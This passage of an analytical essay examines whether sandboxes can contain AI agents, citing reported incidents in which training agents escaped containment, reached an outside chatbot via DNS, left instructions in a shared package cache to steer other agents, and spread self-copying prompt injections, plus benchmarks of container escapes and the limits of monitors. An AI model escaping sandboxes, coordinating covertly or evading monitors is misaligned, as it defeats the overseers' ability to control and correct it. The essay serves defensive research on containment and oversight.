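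Safety researchers also worry that agents may learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder and incidents more damaging as capabilities grow (summarised in Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). Sandboxes would then face more skilful attacks, and monitors that read the models' reasoning would catch fewer of them.

deepy, in *deepy's Shortform*, a series of pseudonymous forum comments, raises a further objection. If a laboratory pauses training only until it has repaired its security, a successful repair may allow it to build more capable models without having made their behaviour any safer.

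#### Green's contribution

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) tries to judge the competing arguments. Green criticises OpenAI's security much as Horatau does, noting that the July repair left in place a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel of the package service's machine. But Green also reports that the excursions continued after the summer's repairs. In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that translates server names into network addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

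Green's most original point is that agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another. During training runs, agents left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what other agents did. Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The same thing could happen between people's personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, though Green had not seen this happen outside experiments.

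Isolation alone is hard to rely on when an agent needs outside input to do its job. A laboratory can remove a shared cache from its training runs, but a personal agent needs to read messages from other people to be of much use.

#### Positions in between

Kapoor and Narayanan accept parts of both arguments. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think 30-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They call for research on control, for usable tools based on what researchers already know, and for changes within companies to make sure staff use those tools. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

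In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. It recommends that organisations disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default, at least at first.

These positions overlap a good deal. Horatau wants monitoring as well as barriers, and few safety researchers would object to closing an open connection. The remaining disagreements are about how strong the barriers are, which connections can stay open, and what defenders can see. Experiments could narrow most of these disagreements.

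### Are containers strong enough?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not generally consider an ordinary container a strong boundary on its own. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its advice, operators should use at least a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, and then add a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

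In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or its harness. For riskier uses, it recommends a robust sandbox with access only to what the task requires. It also recommends separating the agent's code, where possible, from supporting systems and from the servers that run the model. The NCSC warns that an agent may still find a flaw in these controls and escape. The technology news site DIGIT describes a four-level scale in the same advice, from an agent that is not isolated from other work to one on dedicated hardware.

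Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built a benchmark of 18 container-escape tasks, each with a known, planted weakness. The best models at first succeeded in about half of their attempts, but Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once with a much larger token budget. Because the weaknesses are planted, the benchmark does not measure whether models can escape a patched, well-configured system.

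The results nevertheless support the NCSC's advice, since real operators also make configuration mistakes and install updates late. They don't show that a virtual machine is sufficient. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough. Firecracker, which has far less code than the virtual machine software Dinaburg used, may do better. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but that vulnerabilities remained.

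A useful test would give the same strong model the same time and budget against fully updated containers, gVisor and Firecracker, each configured as a careful company would run it. It would record how often the model escaped and how long it took. Testers would have to repeat it for new models, and they would need many attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the true escape rate p could still be about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no escapes is

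(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.

After 300 failed attempts, the rate could therefore still be 1%. The formula also assumes that agents do not learn from one another. If one agent finds a flaw and shares it, the rest may succeed almost every time.

### Can shared services be made safe?

OpenAI removed its package service, but sandboxes still need a source of software and data. Keirstead, a critic of OpenAI's arrangement whom The Stack interviewed, would have agents request packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put them in a location the requesting agents could read but not change. For high-security tests, Keirstead also recommends a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

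The forum writer deepy thinks properly designed read-only services can be safe even if many agents share them. In deepy's view, breaking through both gVisor and a virtual machine is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy, so the services with internet connections are the weakest part of the system. Services without one could still let agents coordinate, but a strict ban on writing to them should prevent most of this.

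A service that appears read-only can still let agents change its state. If a package mirror downloads a package when an agent first requests it, the request changes what the mirror holds, and another agent may be able to detect the change. An operator can avoid this by choosing the packages before the run starts, but some tasks will fail if the selection is incomplete.

Docker, which sells sandboxes, recommends in *17,600 Actions* separating read and write permissions and linking each agent's identity to its activity across runs. These measures would have removed the simplest form of OpenAI's message board and made any remaining misuse easier to trace.

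The incidents therefore give a strong reason to remove write access, shared credentials and internet connections from these services. They are weaker evidence for removing the services altogether, because OpenAI's had all three defects. Testers could check whether a service without these defects is safe by putting two agents in separate sandboxes, giving one a secret message and measuring how much of it reaches the other through the service. They would also need to attack the service, since one that passes no messages may still contain a flaw that lets an agent take control of it.

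### How much usefulness is lost without a network?

Dinaburg writes that people want a capable agent to download and build software, do research and run services. The agent also has to share some resources with the host so that its user can exchange files with it. Each of these connections is a possible way out of the sandbox.

An agent whose model runs on a company's remote servers also cannot be fully disconnected, because the harness must reach the model even if the sandbox has no internet connection. DIGIT reports that at the strictest level of the NCSC's scale for network restrictions, the agent has no external network and its model runs locally. A laboratory can do this with its own models, and others can do it with models whose parameters are public, but customers of most leading models cannot.

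Blocking the network may do little harm to agents that repair code. Ludwig and colleagues found that it hardly changed the pass rates of agents told to work only from the project they were given. But the packages were already in the containers, so this result doesn't apply to projects that still need to be set up. Amazon found that blocking the network can also change the verdict on a correct patch.

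Other work, such as answering email or updating a customer database, requires a connection. An offline agent could draft an email, but this saves less time because someone else must send it. The NCSC recommends blocking connections by default and permitting only those the work requires. If an allowlist isn't precise enough, a proxy that can interpret the service's requests can hold anything outside agreed limits until a person approves it. The NCSC also helped write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

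Companies have a strong incentive to give agents more access. Anthropic wrote in May that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service, and that such access had since become routine. It describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with the agent's access and ability. If training made failures ten times rarer while wider access made each one twenty times as damaging, the expected damage would double.

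Most existing comparisons use benchmarks with environments prepared in advance. A better test would give agents a company's ordinary tasks at each of the NCSC's four levels of network access. It would count the tasks they completed honestly and the hours people spent preparing packages, approving requests and finishing the remaining tasks. Counting those hours would show how much extra human work isolation requires, which a pass rate leaves out.

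### Does isolation hide what defenders need to see?

A virtual machine can hide the programs inside it from security software on the host, as it does with Claude Cowork. A harness outside the virtual machine still handles every command the model issues, and a proxy can record every connection. But neither shows what a program does inside the machine after it starts, such as an installer searching the disk for passwords. Operators can put a monitor inside the sandbox to watch for this, but an agent that gains administrator rights there may be able to turn it off.

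A monitor can see every action and still miss a breach. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and making an outside request are all ordinary steps, and that the breach appears only in the sequence. In OpenAI's case, the sequence also ran across hundreds of sandboxes, so a monitor that checked each one separately could have missed the coordination between them.

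Keirstead told The Stack that OpenAI's environment seemed to have no monitoring beyond a record of the models' output. According to OpenAI's later report, however, a security tool raised an alert in June and staff let the test continue. In an essay on AI safety and security, Alderson writes that the lesson is "Detection is not containment", and quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly said in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) that detection after an incident would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight.

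Even careful reviewers may dismiss warnings when most of them are false. Suppose a laboratory runs 3 million sandboxes a day, as one unit of DeepSeek's platform does, and 30 of them contain a serious attempt to escape. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sandboxes would raise about 27 true alarms and 3,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. At that scale, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the share of attacks the monitor catches.

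In the container benchmark, all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed attacks left the sandbox unresponsive. Marchand and colleagues expect that this would attract attention in a real deployment. But harmless mistakes also crash sandboxes, so a laboratory with thousands of crashes a day would still have to work out which to investigate.

The evidence does not show that weaker isolation would have helped defenders in 2026. OpenAI used ordinary containers and had an alert, but its staff made the wrong decision. To test whether stronger isolation hides attacks, a company could stage the same attempts in containers and in microVMs, among normal work and without warning the staff on duty. It could then compare how many attempts the monitors caught, how many false alarms they raised and how long people took to stop the agents. If microVMs delayed escape by more than they delayed detection, they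 would still be the safer choice.

### Scoring sandboxes

Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is having no way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. A buyer can compare start-up times and prices, but neither measures how long a sandbox would contain a capable agent.

The scientists' open letter proposes an international body to set standards for containment and keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Kapoor and Narayanan would also make companies legally liable for what their agents do, which would give them a financial reason to test their sandboxes before an incident.

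Calculating an escape rate would require companies to report not just failures but also how many runs they had checked, how many of those included an attempt to escape, and the kind of sandbox involved in each attempt. Without those figures, a company that reported two escapes could look worse than one that reported none only because it had run a thousand times as many agents or looked harder for escapes.
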